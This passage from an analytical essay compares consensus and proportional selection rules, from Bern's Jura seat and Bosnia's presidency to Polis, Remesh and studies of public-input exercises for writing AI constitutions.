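The rule first changed a result in 2014. Manfred Bühler came seventh overall, which would normally have won him the last seat, and Philippe Perrenoud came eighth. Perrenoud kept his seat because his two vote counts multiply to about 509 million, while Bühler's multiply to about 467 million. The official figures are in the cantonal government's election report, *Gesamterneuerungswahlen des Grossen Rats und des Regierungsrats vom 30. März 2014* (Regierungsrat des Kantons Bern, 2014).

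Perrenoud's lead of 970 votes in the region outweighed Bühler's lead of 8,489 in the whole canton. Mueller and colleagues calculate that Bühler would have needed 8,563 more votes from outside the region to win. For these two candidates, one more vote in the Bernese Jura raised the score by the same amount as 16 to 20 votes elsewhere.

The result also decided who controlled the government. Bühlmann (2025), in *Regierungsratswahlen Bern 2014*, describes how the centre-right parties built up Bühler as a candidate to take this seat and end the left-green majority of four to three. A separatist party in the region endorsed Perrenoud instead of running a candidate, which kept the left's regional vote together. Bühler accepted the outcome because the rules had been clear, but said Perrenoud had lost legitimacy in the canton as a whole.

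In March 2026 the rule made no difference. Pierre Alain Schnegg came first in the Bernese Jura and fifth overall, so he would have won a seat on an ordinary count (Staatskanzlei des Kantons Bern, *Regierungsratswahl 29.03.2026*, 2026). His score under the rule, calculated from the district figures, was the highest of all 16 candidates, including those not eligible for the guaranteed seat.

Mueller and colleagues cover nine ballots between 1994 and 2018, and the rule changed the winner only in 2014. Two of the nine had only one eligible candidate. These ballots show that the rule is workable and that a loser accepted it, but there are too few of them to show much about its effects.

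### How it differs from the Polis score

Taking a square root does not change the order of the candidates. Bern multiplies votes while Polis multiplies rates, but this does not change the order either, because the same electorate votes on every candidate. The Bern rule is therefore the product formula of group-aware consensus applied to two groups, the region and the canton.

These two groups overlap, unlike opinion groups in Polis, because the region's votes count in both totals. To see the effect, take the 100-person example from the theory section, with B, the group of 30, in place of the Bernese Jura. Statement b1 has 30 approvals in B and 30 overall, so it scores 30 × 30 = 900. Statement c1 has 15 in B and 50 overall, so it scores 15 × 50 = 750 and loses to b1. If the groups were instead B and everyone else, b1 would score 30 × 0 = 0 and c1 would score 15 × 35 = 525. With the overlap,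 the smaller group's favourite can score above 0 even if nobody else approves it, but a statement with no support in the smaller group still scores 0.

In Bern the region is too small to exploit this. In 2006 Zuber won the most votes in the region but hardly any elsewhere, and his score was less than a third of Perrenoud's. In 2014 the overlap did not change the winner, because Perrenoud also comes first when the region's votes are multiplied by those from the rest of the canton.

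Bern's groups are also territorial. Everyone knows the boundary before the election, so parties can choose candidates with the rule in mind, as they did in 2014. Participants in a Polis exercise do not know beforehand which opinion group they will end up in or who else will be in it.

The Bern rule gives the region a strong say over its own seat, and voters fill the other six by an ordinary count. Polis applies its score to every statement, so one group's rejection can keep any of them off the list. An organiser could copy the Bern rule by filling most places by total approvals and reserving one for a minority. In the example, that would give three a statements and one b, the same list as proportional approval voting. But the organiser would first have to decide that B deserved a reserved place.

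### How well it protects the minority

Mueller and colleagues call the rule an "almost ideal mix" of accommodating the minority and respecting the majority. They judge it by whether it protects the minority's freedom, leaves the majority's votes enough weight, and prescribes a procedure instead of an outcome. By these criteria, they prefer it to Bern's other protections, which include a regional council and guaranteed seats in parliament. Their main reservation is that it covers only one government seat and does not apply to referendums, where Swiss voters make many important decisions.

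These tests assess design and don't measure whether French speakers are more satisfied. Maxime Zuber, who co-wrote the article, is apparently the same Maxime Zuber who lost in 2006, so the article's praise does not come only from people the rule has favoured.

The evidence that the rule favours moderates is weaker. In 2006 it favoured Perrenoud, a moderate, over a separatist, but Perrenoud would have won on an ordinary count anyway. In 1986 it would have elected Aubry, a hardliner against separatism, over the more moderate Hofstetter. If a region's voters prefer a hardliner by a wide enough margin, their extra weight can elect that candidate over a rival with broader support.

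Conditions in Bern also favour the rule. The main parties compete in both languages, and Mueller and colleagues expect such arrangements to work best where divisions are not too deep. The best-known proposal to use the rule elsewhere is for a country with much deeper divisions.

### Bosnia's presidency

Bosnia and Herzegovina has a three-member presidency. Under the *BiH Election Law*, as amended in 2024, voters in the Federation, one of the country's two regions, elect a Bosniak and a Croat, while voters in Republika Srpska, the other region, elect a Serb. Each voter in the Federation can vote for a candidate for either the Bosniak or the Croat seat, but not both.

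The arrangement excludes anyone who belongs to none of these three peoples. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for the presidency or the upper house of parliament, so they took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. ESI's *Lost in the Bosnian labyrinth* reports that in December 2009 the court held, by 16 votes to 1, that requiring candidates to declare themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb breached Protocol No. 12 to the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits discrimination. A partly dissenting opinion, reproduced on Lexploria, objected that dividing posts among the three peoples had been central to the agreement that ended the war.

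Even members of the three peoples are barred from the presidency if they live in the wrong region. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, points out in its *Opinion on different proposals for the Election of the Presidency* that a Serb from the Federation cannot serve, and neither can a Bosniak or a Croat from Republika Srpska.

Many Croats object instead that Bosniaks, the larger group in the Federation, can decide who holds the Croat seat. In 2022 Željko Komšić won it with 227,540 votes to Borjana Krišto's 180,255, according to the ElectionGuide database. The dispute is partly about Croats' status. Kasapović writes in *Lijphart and Horowitz in Bosnia and Herzegovina* that Croats are not formally a national minority but are becoming one in practice.

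The Bern rule has been suggested as an answer to both problems. *Ustavne reforme u BiH* (Bochsler 2010), a set of slides for a March presentation, included Bern among ideas for representing Bosnia's peoples without discrimination. *Non-discriminatory Rules and Ethnic Representation* (Bochsler 2012) then examined how such models could apply to the presidency. If votes are weighted by territory, candidates need not declare their ethnicity, so Sejdić or Finci could stand. Bern still restricts who can hold its seat, which is reserved for French speakers.

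In *From Dayton to Bernese Jura*, Pepić and Kasapović (2023) argue that critics blame Bosnia's troubles on consociational power-sharing and overlook the presidency's centripetal rule, which lets voters help choose another group's member. Pepić and Kasapović think this rule has worked badly. To address the Croat complaint, they would multiply each candidate's total votes by the candidate's votes in Croat-majority municipalities, which would make it harder for voters in mainly Bosniak areas to decide the Croat seat.

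In 2022, Komšić received 1.26 times as many votes as Krišto. Under this rule, Krišto would still have won if she had beaten him by more than that ratio in the Croat-majority municipalities, and she would have won easily if her support was concentrated there, as the complaint implies.

But the proposal would give no extra weight to Croats who live elsewhere. Bochsler and Kapidžić (2023) raise this objection to territorial rules in general in *The Voters You Select Affect the Representation You Get*, a reply to other proposals by Pepić. They also warn that such rules can deepen the divisions they are meant to manage. In Bosnia, someone would have to decide which municipalities count, and people would have a new reason to fight over municipal boundaries and census results.

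### Groups fixed in law and groups that form themselves

Lijphart prefers groups that form themselves through PR. If the law guarantees seats to particular groups, lawmakers must first decide which groups deserve them, and officials may have to decide who belongs. Under PR, any large enough group can win a seat by voting for the same party, whether its members share a language, a religion or an opinion. Members can also leave the group by voting differently at the next election.

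Fixed groups can be awkward even where relations are good, as in Bern. About two fifths of the canton's French speakers live outside the Bernese Jura, so they cannot hold the guaranteed seat and their votes get no extra weight. The votes of German speakers inside the region do get extra weight.

The canton also guarantees French speakers a proportional number of parliamentary seats in the bilingual district of Biel-Seeland, so it has to count French speakers there. Its government found this increasingly difficult because newer surveys are only samples and let people name several main languages, and municipal registers record language in different ways. For the 2014 election, the government went back to the 2000 census, which gave French speakers 3 of the district's 26 seats.

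Groups that form themselves avoid these problems, but they have to be large enough to win a seat. With seven seats to fill, d'Hondt guarantees a seat only to a party with more than 12.5 per cent of the vote. French speakers are about 8 per cent of Bern's population, so PR would not guarantee them the seat that the constitution gives them. Under PR, Sejdić and Finci could have stood in Bosnia's elections, but Roma or Jewish voters might still have been unable to elect anyone.

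### Finding the groups in votes on statements

Organisers of public-input exercises face the same choice but have more options. They can name the groups in advance, use software to identify them from the votes, average over many possible groupings, or use a proportional rule that needs no groups.

On Remesh, the organiser usually names the groups. Blair and colleagues give the example of Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding exercise. Participants can know the categories beforehand and object to them, and nobody can change them by voting strategically. People who fit none of the categories can still vote, but under minimum-group approval their votes don't affect any statement's score. A named group's average also hides the views of minorities within it.

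Polis instead computes groups from its map of opinions. The map's two axes come from principal component analysis, which finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then the combination that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. K-means then places k centres on the map and assigns each participant to the nearest one. It moves each centre to the average position of its participants, reassigns them, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The software tries k from two to five and keeps the value that best separates the groups.

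Earlier calculations for the 100-person example treated A and B as the groups, but Polis would find four. The participants differ over the a and b statements and also over the c statements, so they fall into tight clusters of 35, 35, 15 and 15. Every statement then has full approval in two clusters and none in the other two. All ten statements would score 0 if Polis didn't adjust its rates, but with the adjustment the a statements score 0.0033, the c statements 0.0015 and the b statements 0.0006. The rule that selected c1 to c4 when the groups were A and B now selects a1 to a4, the majority's list.

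This happens because the adjustment gives less weight to a unanimous rejection by 15 people than to one by 35, and the opponents of the a statements are all in the two smaller clusters. A cross-group score can therefore leave out the minority it is supposed to protect. In larger exercises, the five-group limit also forces the software to merge many small minorities into bigger clusters, where they lose their near-veto.

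### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues avoid relying on one division. Each statement y splits the participants into those who approve it and those who do not. They score statement x on every such split and take the average. For pairwise disagreement, the score on one split is

4 × w × (1 − w) × r₁(x) × r₂(x)

where w is the share of participants who approve y, and r₁ and r₂ are the approval rates of x on the two sides. They prove that this average is equivalent to the sum over pairs of approvers described in the theory section. Their other measure, p-mean bridging, applies the family of averages from the same section to each split. The results below use its strictest setting, the lower of the two rates.

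The 100-person example gives these results:

| Where the groups come from | Score used | a1 | b1 | c1 | List chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance (A and B) | Lowest rate | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | c1 to c4 |
| Computed by Polis | Adjusted product | 0.0033 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | a1 to a4 |
| Ten splits, averaged | Lowest rate | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.30 | c1 to c4 |
| Ten splits, averaged | Pairwise disagreement | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | a1 to a4 |
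| No groups | Proportional approval voting | | | | three a's, one b |

The averages of the lowest rates for a1 and c1 are very close, and a fifth c statement with the same approvers would reverse their order, with a1 scoring 0.32 and c1 0.27. Every statement counts as one division, so a disagreement that prompts many statements has more influence than one that prompts few. The rule leaves out minorities whose main disagreement with everyone else hardly appears in the pool. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the statements reflecting real divisions of opinion. They suggest that moderators or a language model could give less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, but the result would then depend partly on how they judged each statement.

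The measures were tested on approval votes collected at the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. In the 2007 data the centrist François Bayrou had the highest approval, at 47 per cent, and both new measures ranked him first. The Polis score ranked him 11th of 12 because of how the software had divided the voters. In a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle, a different statement came first under each measure. Under the Polis score it was a worry that higher prices would make customers spend less (59 per cent approval). Under the lowest-rate average it was a demand that businesses pay a livable wage (63 per cent), and under pairwise disagreement it was a more general statement that something must be done about income inequality (72 per cent).

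Blair and colleagues then deleted votes from the French data at random and checked how well each measure reproduced its own original ranking. Both new measures stayed close to their original rankings, but the Polis score became noticeably less reliable once fewer than half the votes remained. When they deleted votes in a way that imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show, the Polis ranking was negatively correlated with the original when few votes remained, which is worse than a random order. The median Polis dataset in a public collection has 15.5 per cent of its possible votes, and Huang and colleagues' exercise had about 14 per cent.

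This is a serious warning, but the test may exaggerate the problem. With 15 per cent of votes left, the average voter in the 2002 data has judged between two and three of the 16 candidates. If Blair and colleagues applied Polis's minimum of seven votes to the reduced data, as their description implies, only about 15 of the 2,597 voters would have remained to form the groups. Participants in Huang and colleagues' exercise cast 38 votes each on average, which gives the software much more data on each person.

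### Doing without groups

Justified representation is closest to Lijphart's preference, because its groups form themselves around the statements people approve. It leaves out groups that are too small, like French speakers under PR in Bern. A minority of 8 per cent has no claim of its own until the list has 13 places, and a minority of 5 per cent has none until it has 20. It can also leave out larger groups whose members split over wording. If 30 of 100 participants share a concern but divide evenly between two statements about it, neither statement gets the 25 approvals needed for a claim on a list of four.

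An organiser worried about a particular small minority may therefore still have to name it, and defend that choice to the minorities left out. The Bern rule would then prevent the majority from deciding by itself which statement filled the minority's place, but it would work only if enough members of that minority took part. In a sample of 1,000 that mirrored the population, a minority of 1 per cent would have about ten members, and two or three of them could decide the statement.

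## Experiments and simulations with selection rules

The 100-person example shows how far the rules can differ, but it assumes that everyone in a group votes the same way, and real participants may not. Researchers have applied the rules to real votes, to votes simulated by language models, and in a few cases to live groups. Most of these studies reuse old data, so they show what each rule would have selected but not how participants would have reacted.

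### Who ends up with nothing on the list

If the analogy with elections holds, a rule based on total approvals should exclude minorities, and a cross-group rule should favour moderate statements over those of people with stronger views. Revel and colleagues tested both predictions on comments about campus protests from two Remesh sessions with about 300 Americans each.

Revel and colleagues chose eight comments for each of ten questions in three ways. The first used total approvals. The second used minimum-group approval, with participants grouped by whether they described themselves as left, centre or right. The third used Perspective, a set of Google classifiers that rate the text itself for qualities such as curiosity, nuance and respect. The researchers then required each list to satisfy justified representation and measured what changed.

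| Comments chosen by | Lists that already met the standard | People with no approved comment, before | After | Score given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 3 of 10 | 18% | 5% | about 5% |
| Minimum-group approval | 5 of 10 | 15% | 4% | about 6% |
| Perspective | 10 of 10 | 4% | 2% | about 15% |

With 300 participants and eight places, any 38 people who approve the same comment have a claim to representation. Seven of the ten majority lists and five of the ten cross-group lists left at least one such group unrepresented. The cross-group lists left slightly fewer people without any comment they approved than the majority lists did. In the invented example they left many more, 50 against 30, because the only shared statements all appealed to the same half of each group, whereas the real comments were more varied.

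Enforcing the standard on the two approval-based rules improved representation on the left, in the centre and on the right for every question. The cross-group lists had therefore missed people in the centre as well as at the ideological ends.

Revel and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a proportional rule can achieve this only by lowering the cross-group score of a list of eight comments by seven eighths. The loss is smaller if participants fall into a few groups, each with a comment that all its members approve. With three such groups, three comments cover everyone and the other five places can go to the highest-scoring comments, so the list keeps at least five eighths of its score. In the protest data, one or two comments were enough to meet every claim. Carey and Hix found a similar pattern in parliaments, where a few seats per district bring most of the possible gain in proportionality.

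The Perspective lists met the standard every time, although the classifiers don't use data on who approves what. Revel and colleagues suggest that thoughtful, respectful comments may appeal across more divisions than the three political groups capture. Another possible explanation they give is that Remesh's model, which predicted most of the votes, predicted more approval for longer comments, and these also tend to score well on Perspective.

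The predicted votes are a weakness of the whole study. If the predictions understate how much people differ, a short list will seem to represent more people than it does.

Hafid and colleagues used the same Remesh data, and their findings held when they repeated the comparison on votes from a virtual British citizens' assembly, where no votes were missing. In the main test, they separated questions by difficulty. Five opinions picked at random left fewer than 5 per cent of people with nothing they approved of on four "consensual" questions, but more than 20 per cent on two "controversial" ones.

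On the controversial questions, choosing by total approvals did no better than picking at random, and sometimes did worse. The most popular opinions tended to be similar, so the same people approved them. Minimum-group approval consistently did better than total approvals, but usually worse than rules based on justified representation. This supports Lijphart's view that majority rule is tolerable where people largely agree and risky where they do not, though the evidence comes from only two questions.

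Hafid and colleagues also tried balanced justified representation, which assigns each chosen opinion an equal share of the participants, and their own version, which avoids near-duplicates. Their version left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had two or three opinions. On somewhat longer lists, a method that spread its choices across the range of voting patterns could beat both ordinary and balanced justified representation, though it does not guarantee anyone representation. The balanced rules were quick approximations, because checking the exact standard is too slow for large exercises.

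They report that proportional lists were about as consensual as majority lists, but they scored each list only by its most widely acceptable opinion, so a list with one such opinion and several divisive ones would score well. Their test for near-duplicates is also hard to interpret, because the stated threshold would match two opinions even if participants' votes on them differed four times out of five.

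### Majorities and minorities judging AI answers

Requiring only a majority can let through something a minority finds intolerable, while allowing vetoes can cause deadlock. Dong and colleagues looked for both failures in five datasets. CoVal, the one closest to AI principles, contains 319 cases in which annotators ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any answer as unacceptable.

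With four answers, people who all rank the same answer last prefer three quarters of the options to it. Under the disapproval veto core, they can block that answer if they make up more than a quarter of the annotators and all find it unacceptable. In 50 cases, or 16 per cent, a majority pass mark accepted at least one answer that such a minority could have blocked.

The disapproval veto core failed in the opposite way about as often. In 52 cases it accepted an answer that most annotators found unacceptable. This can happen when the annotators who oppose an answer disagree about which answer is worst. The approval-weighted veto core, which makes unpopular options easier to block, avoided both failures. The table counts each rule's failures on CoVal and three other datasets.

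| Rule and failure | AI answers (319) | Election surveys (9) | Kidney allocation (60) | Self-driving cars (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority pass mark accepts something a minority could block | 50 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| Disapproval veto core accepts something most people reject | 52 | 9 | 60 | 60 |
| Approval-weighted veto core does either | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the definition of the approval-weighted rule. The rule rejected all ten statements in the 100-person example, but in these datasets it accepted roughly as many options as the majority pass mark did. Its choices on CoVal were also robust, since in the median case coalitions would have needed about two and a half times their ordinary blocking power to remove even the most vulnerable answer it accepted.

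These results are evidence against the fear that a graded veto will usually leave a constitution empty. They cannot show whether people would overuse the veto, as parties in Northern Ireland overused the petition of concern, because the CoVal annotators were judging answers and had no faction to defend, and Dong and colleagues assume that everyone reports their views honestly.

Agreement was also common. In 175 of the 319 cases, there was at least one answer that every annotator accepted. Flagging was optional, though, so some of that acceptance may have been indifference. The majority pass mark and both veto cores each also accepted an answer that somebody had rejected in 132 to 154 of those cases. Dong and colleagues count this as a failure, but it would not be one for principles on separate subjects.

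### A majority rule that seeks common ground

Schulze's rule follows majorities, so in theory it can select a statement that a large minority detests. Chooi and colleagues used simulated voters to measure how far its choices fall outside the proportional veto core. Using invented personal profiles designed to reflect the US population, they had a language model write a statement on a political topic for each of 100 people. The model then ranked all 100 statements on each person's behalf. The researchers gave each voting rule only 20 of the people and 20 of the statements, then judged its choice against the full set. They repeated this 40 times for each of six topics.

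Their measure is the smallest margin that must be added to the blocking condition before no coalition can block the chosen statement. A statement in the core scores zero. On abortion, where the rules differed most, the average margins in percentage points were:

| How the statement was chosen | Mixed population | Conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| A rule designed to find the veto core | 0.1 | 0.1 |
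| Borda count (points for each place in a ranking) | 0.8 | – |
| Schulze | 1.1 | – |
| Plurality (most first choices) | 8.7 | – |
| At random | 6.1 | 17.5 |
| Model writes one, knowing only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Model writes one, given 20 statements and rankings | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| Model writes one, given 20 voters' profiles | 0.3 | 10.7 |

Schulze's rule came close to the core, with an average margin of about one point on abortion and less than half a point on the other five topics. This is probably because opinion on such topics runs roughly from left to right, and the statement that wins every head-to-head contest then tends to be near the median voter. The danger that Chooi and colleagues describe, in which a majority slightly prefers a statement that insults a minority, can arise only if someone writes such a statement.

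Plurality did worse than random choice on all six topics. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement can win with a few first choices even if almost everyone else ranks it low. In a parliamentary election, tactical voting (Duverger's psychological effect) would reduce this problem, but the simulated voters could not vote tactically. The result is weak evidence about counting approvals, since a participant can approve many statements at once.

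The same model wrote the statements and ranked them, so the simulated public may be more orderly than a real one. Chooi and colleagues also applied the voting rules to rankings from an existing public collection, and the rules came out in the same order.

The choice of rule has practical importance because the best-known AI system for finding common ground, the Habermas machine, relies on Schulze's method. Tessler and colleagues presented it in the journal *Science* in 2024. According to Chooi and colleagues, it uses the method twice:

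1. The members of a group write down their opinions, and a specially trained language model drafts 16 possible group statements.
2. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and Schulze's method picks a winner.
3. The system repeats these steps until it has four winning drafts.
4. The members rank those four themselves, and Schulze's method picks the final statement.

Tessler and colleagues tested the system in a citizens' assembly and found that members' views moved towards a common position. Fish and colleagues report that participants also preferred its statements to those of human mediators.

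Tessler and colleagues then examined whether minorities had any influence. They divided each group by whether members had agreed or disagreed with an initial question, and converted every opinion and the winning statement into numerical representations of their meaning. They used a regression to estimate how much each member's opinion contributed to the winning statement. The minority's opinions had a weight well above zero.

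This result looks like evidence against the prediction that a majoritarian rule ignores minorities, but Chooi and colleagues point out that it holds only on average and guarantees nothing to any particular group. The measure is also weak because a statement mentioning a minority's concern only to dismiss it might still resemble what the minority wrote.

The minority's influence probably comes more from the drafting than from the vote. Schulze's method does not favor compromise, but the members choose among drafts that a model wrote from everybody's opinions. The model's role is therefore like that of a candidate in a centripetal election, and nobody has that role when participants write the statements themselves.

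The drafting model's own assumptions therefore matter, and the right-hand column of the table shows how wrong they can be. When all the voters were conservatives, a model that knew only the topic wrote abortion statements that missed the core by almost 28 points, worse than choosing an existing statement at random. Giving it profiles of 20 voters reduced the margin to about 11. A model may treat the middle of national opinion as common ground even when the views of the voters it is writing for are centered elsewhere.

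Chooi and colleagues write that model-written statements did better than those chosen by Schulze's rule in the mixed population. Their averages support this for abortion, but on four of the six topics Schulze's rule had a smaller margin than a model that had seen the same statements and rankings. In the Habermas machine, members can at least rank a poor draft last, though this helps only if one of the other three drafts is better.

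### A statement for every fifth of the public

Fish and colleagues use language models to write a proportional list of statements instead of a single compromise, an approach they call generative social choice. In August 2024, they tried it on abortion policy with 100 US residents, chosen to match the population by gender and by voting in the 2020 presidential election. The participants explained their views in their own words and rated five example statements.

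To write a list of five statements, the system looks for one that at least 20 of the 100 people would rate highly. It adds that statement to the list, sets aside the 20 people the statement suits best, and repeats the search among the remaining 80, then 60, and so on. The single transferable vote similarly uses up a quota of ballots for each candidate it elects. A language model drafts the statements and predicts how people would rate them. Fish and colleagues checked such predictions against real ratings and found that the predictions were off by a little less than one point on a seven-point scale.

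Of the five finished statements, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. This split broadly matches national polls.

A new sample of 100 people then rated the list. Fish and colleagues assigned 20 of them to each statement so as to maximize the average rating. Of these people, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one gave a rating below "well". The median rating across all the statements in the survey was only "moderately". The list could therefore give people with opposed views a statement that each found accurate, which no single statement could have done.

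It is less certain how much of this success is due to the proportional procedure. Fish and colleagues also had a language model write five statements in one step from all the answers, and 78 of the 100 people rated their assigned statement from that list in the top two categories. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average ratings were 5.31 for the proportional list and 5.15 for the one-step list.

The proportional list had a clearer advantage when Fish and colleagues looked for neglected groups. For each list, they looked for people who would all have been better represented by the same statement from the other list. The largest such group had five members for the proportional list and nine for the simple one. A violation of balanced justified representation would have required a group of 20, so neither list failed. But the test covered only ten statements, and 20 people might all have preferred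 the same statement outside those ten.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) contrasts generative social choice with the Habermas machine and describes generative social choice as the only method of its kind at the time with a provable guarantee of representation. However, the proof assumes that the model predicts people's ratings perfectly and always finds the best possible statement.

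Boehmer and colleagues studied what happens when it does not. They tested a newer version of the procedure, which also limits the total length of the list, on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. A language model, rather than the participants, judged how well each statement matched each person's text. By its ratings, between 5 and 19 per cent of the alternative statements tested would have revealed a neglected group, compared with between 13 and 65 per cent when a model wrote the list in one step from the same texts. The procedure did better than the one-step method on all four datasets, but it did not fully meet its guarantee on any of them.

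Boehmer and colleagues also mention an earlier pilot, with hundreds of participants, on how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. It also produced five statements. A list like this accurately shows a developer how the public is divided, but it does not settle what the chatbot should do, because the researchers asked participants in the pilots whether a statement captured their own view, not whether they could accept the other four.

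### Voting methods and the sense of fairness

Studies of elections suggest that losers are more content under consensual institutions. To test whether this holds for AI rules, researchers need to ask participants about the process as well as the result. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2025) asked about both in *Aligning AI with Public Values*. Their 114 participants, all US residents, discussed how a chatbot should interpret a video of a 2020 presidential debate, first with an AI system and then in groups. The participants then divided voting tokens among four options: leave the model as it was, have it give more specific facts, add a way for users to send feedback, or have it analyse the speakers' emotions.

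Sharma and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four voting systems. In two of them, each token counted as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which a person's votes for an option equal the square root of the tokens they put on it, so four tokens give two votes and nine give three. This lets people show that they care strongly about something, but dominating the vote takes many tokens. Within each pair, one system gave everyone the same number of tokens and the other gave a fifth of the participants 80 per cent of the tokens. The table shows the average share of their tokens that participants gave to each option.

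| Voting system | Leave as is | More facts | User feedback | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal tokens | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% |
| Quadratic, unequal tokens | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% |
| One token per vote, equal tokens | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% |
| One token per vote, unequal tokens | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that voting methods significantly influence outcomes, but "more facts" came first in every condition. Most voting rules will choose an option that is popular with everybody. Each condition had fewer than 31 people, so the differences between conditions may be mostly chance. The options did not clearly divide people by party. Republicans seemed less keen than Democrats on more facts and keener on user feedback, but neither difference was statistically significant.

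The method had more effect on how people judged the process. Those who used quadratic voting, and those who had equal tokens, were more confident that the distribution of voting power would not produce an unexpected outcome. Equal tokens also raised ratings of political equality. But all four groups rated the voting process similarly overall, from 3.9 to 4.2 out of 5, and a group with unequal tokens gave the highest rating. Sharma and colleagues compared many ratings, so a few differences would probably look significant by chance.

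This is only indirect evidence on majority, consensus and proportional selection, because none of the four systems was a cross-group or proportional rule. It suggests that participants notice whether power is equal, which may matter for cross-group scores that give members of a small group more weight. Some participants also doubted that developers would act on the vote, and no selection rule can remove that concern.

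Researchers could test the prediction about losers more closely by using one set of votes to produce a majority list, a cross-group list and a proportional list, then showing each participant one of them at random. They would explain the rule that produced the list and ask people whose favourite statements had failed whether they accepted the result. The existing studies of Remesh data contain most of what this experiment needs, but not the participants' reactions.

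### Societies of simulated agents

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) tried to compare institutions directly in a small simulated society made up entirely of language-model agents. The society had ten citizens, four legislators from different parties, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. Each had an invented life story with fears, grudges and hidden aims. The agents debated, passed laws and held elections over ten rounds, during which they faced a budget crisis and a water shortage.

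The design varied the electoral system (plurality, PR or ranked-choice voting), the constitution (minimal or a charter of democratic principles) and the debate (free or led by the mediator). It could therefore have compared majoritarian and proportional elections under otherwise equal conditions, which countries never provide. But all the results Srinivasan and Patapati report come from plurality elections, so they don't show whether PR would have changed the agents' behaviour.

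The charter and the mediator had a large reported effect. An index of power-seeking fell from 1.85 with neither to 0.92 with the charter alone and 0.45 with both, while the number of laws passed rose from two to nine. The mediator drafted compromises that gave each party something, much as coalition talks do. This fits the view that much of the benefit of consensus democracy comes from negotiation.

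However, software computes the index by scanning the agents' speeches and proposals for language such as calls to bypass the legislature or suspend civil liberties. The charter instructs legislators to avoid procedural manipulation and to put public welfare above their faction. A lower score may therefore show only that language models follow instructions about what to say. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran few repetitions, and their published configuration lists one run for each combination of institutions.

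More runs would not fix the basic problem that language models are trained on a great deal of political science and history. If simulated parties formed coalitions under PR, it might be because the training text describes parties doing so. The agents also have no careers, taxes or neighbours, and ten rounds are too few for the slow changes in parties and habits that Lijphart's theory depends on. A simulation like this cannot establish how people would behave under workable rules, but it can reveal that a set of rules is unworkable, for example because two clauses conflict, before anyone tries it on people.

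Simulation is more reliable for studying the model itself than for predicting how people would vote. A researcher could give the same model a majority list, a cross-group list and a proportional list in turn as its instructions, and ask it questions where the principles conflict. This would show directly whether a minority's principle affects the answers or only appears on the list.

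## Public-input exercises by AI developers

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project ran the kind of exercise that the simulations imitate. They applied a selection rule to the votes of 1,002 US adults and trained a model on the resulting list of principles. OpenAI has since funded and run its own exercises. In each case, the developer or the researchers it worked with chose the rule and made many decisions after the voting ended.

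### What a score of 0.723 required

Huang and colleagues used group-aware consensus, the product of the agreement rates in each opinion group, to rank the 275 statements that remained after moderation. They went down the ranking until the public's list had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work if the two lists were about equally long and dense. The effective cut-off was a score of 0.723, above the median of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed. After merging, these became 75 principles.

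Polis found two opinion groups. A chart in the paper gives them 708 and 386 members, which adds up to more than the number of participants, so only the rough proportions, 65 to 35, are usable. With two groups, a score of 0.723 means about 85 per cent agreement in both (0.85 × 0.85), or full agreement in one and 72 per cent in the other. A vote of "pass" lowers the score as much as a vote of "disagree", because the rate is the share of voters who agree. These invented statements show where the line falls:

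| Agreement in the larger group | Agreement in the smaller group | Overall | Score | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | yes |
| 73% | 100% | 83% | 0.73 | yes |
| 98% | 70% | 88% | 0.69 | no |
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.72 | no |

With groups of these sizes, any statement with overall agreement above about 90 per cent passes, and any statement below about 82 per cent fails. Between those two figures, the result depends on which group the agreement comes from.

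If everyone else agrees, 28 per cent of the smaller group, or about a tenth of all participants, can keep a statement out by withholding agreement. It takes about 15 per cent of all participants if those withholding agreement are spread evenly over both groups, and about 18 per cent if they are all in the larger group.

In practice, far fewer people decided each case. An average statement received at most 139 votes, perhaps 49 of them from the smaller group, so about 14 people in that group who disagreed or passed could block a statement that everyone else liked. Chance therefore had a large influence. If the 139 voters were a random sample, a statement with a true score of 0.723 could easily have scored from 0.62 to 0.83. With the median at 0.70, many statements must have been close enough to the threshold for a different set of voters to change the result.

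### The statements that failed

Some statements failed because few people liked them. These included statements that AI should have emotion, should not give advice, should be an ordained minister, and should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Others failed because the two groups disagreed. Huang and colleagues give two opposing examples: that AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

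Both of these were among the 21 seed statements that the researchers wrote to start the conversation. They had tagged eight of the seeds as potentially controversial, including ones on free speech, historical injustice, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. Only one of those eight, on conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart among the 75 adopted principles, compared with at least ten of the other 13.

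This fits the analogy with centripetal elections, since cross-group scores should favour moderate statements. But it is weak evidence, because some of the controversial seed statements might also have missed a cut-off based on total agreement.

The list leaves out both opposites, which avoids a contradiction that a proportional rule might have allowed but doesn't settle what the model should do when a user's wishes conflict with the interests of others. In those cases, the model has to rely on vaguer principles, such as respecting human autonomy and encouraging the common good, or on whatever it learned elsewhere in training.

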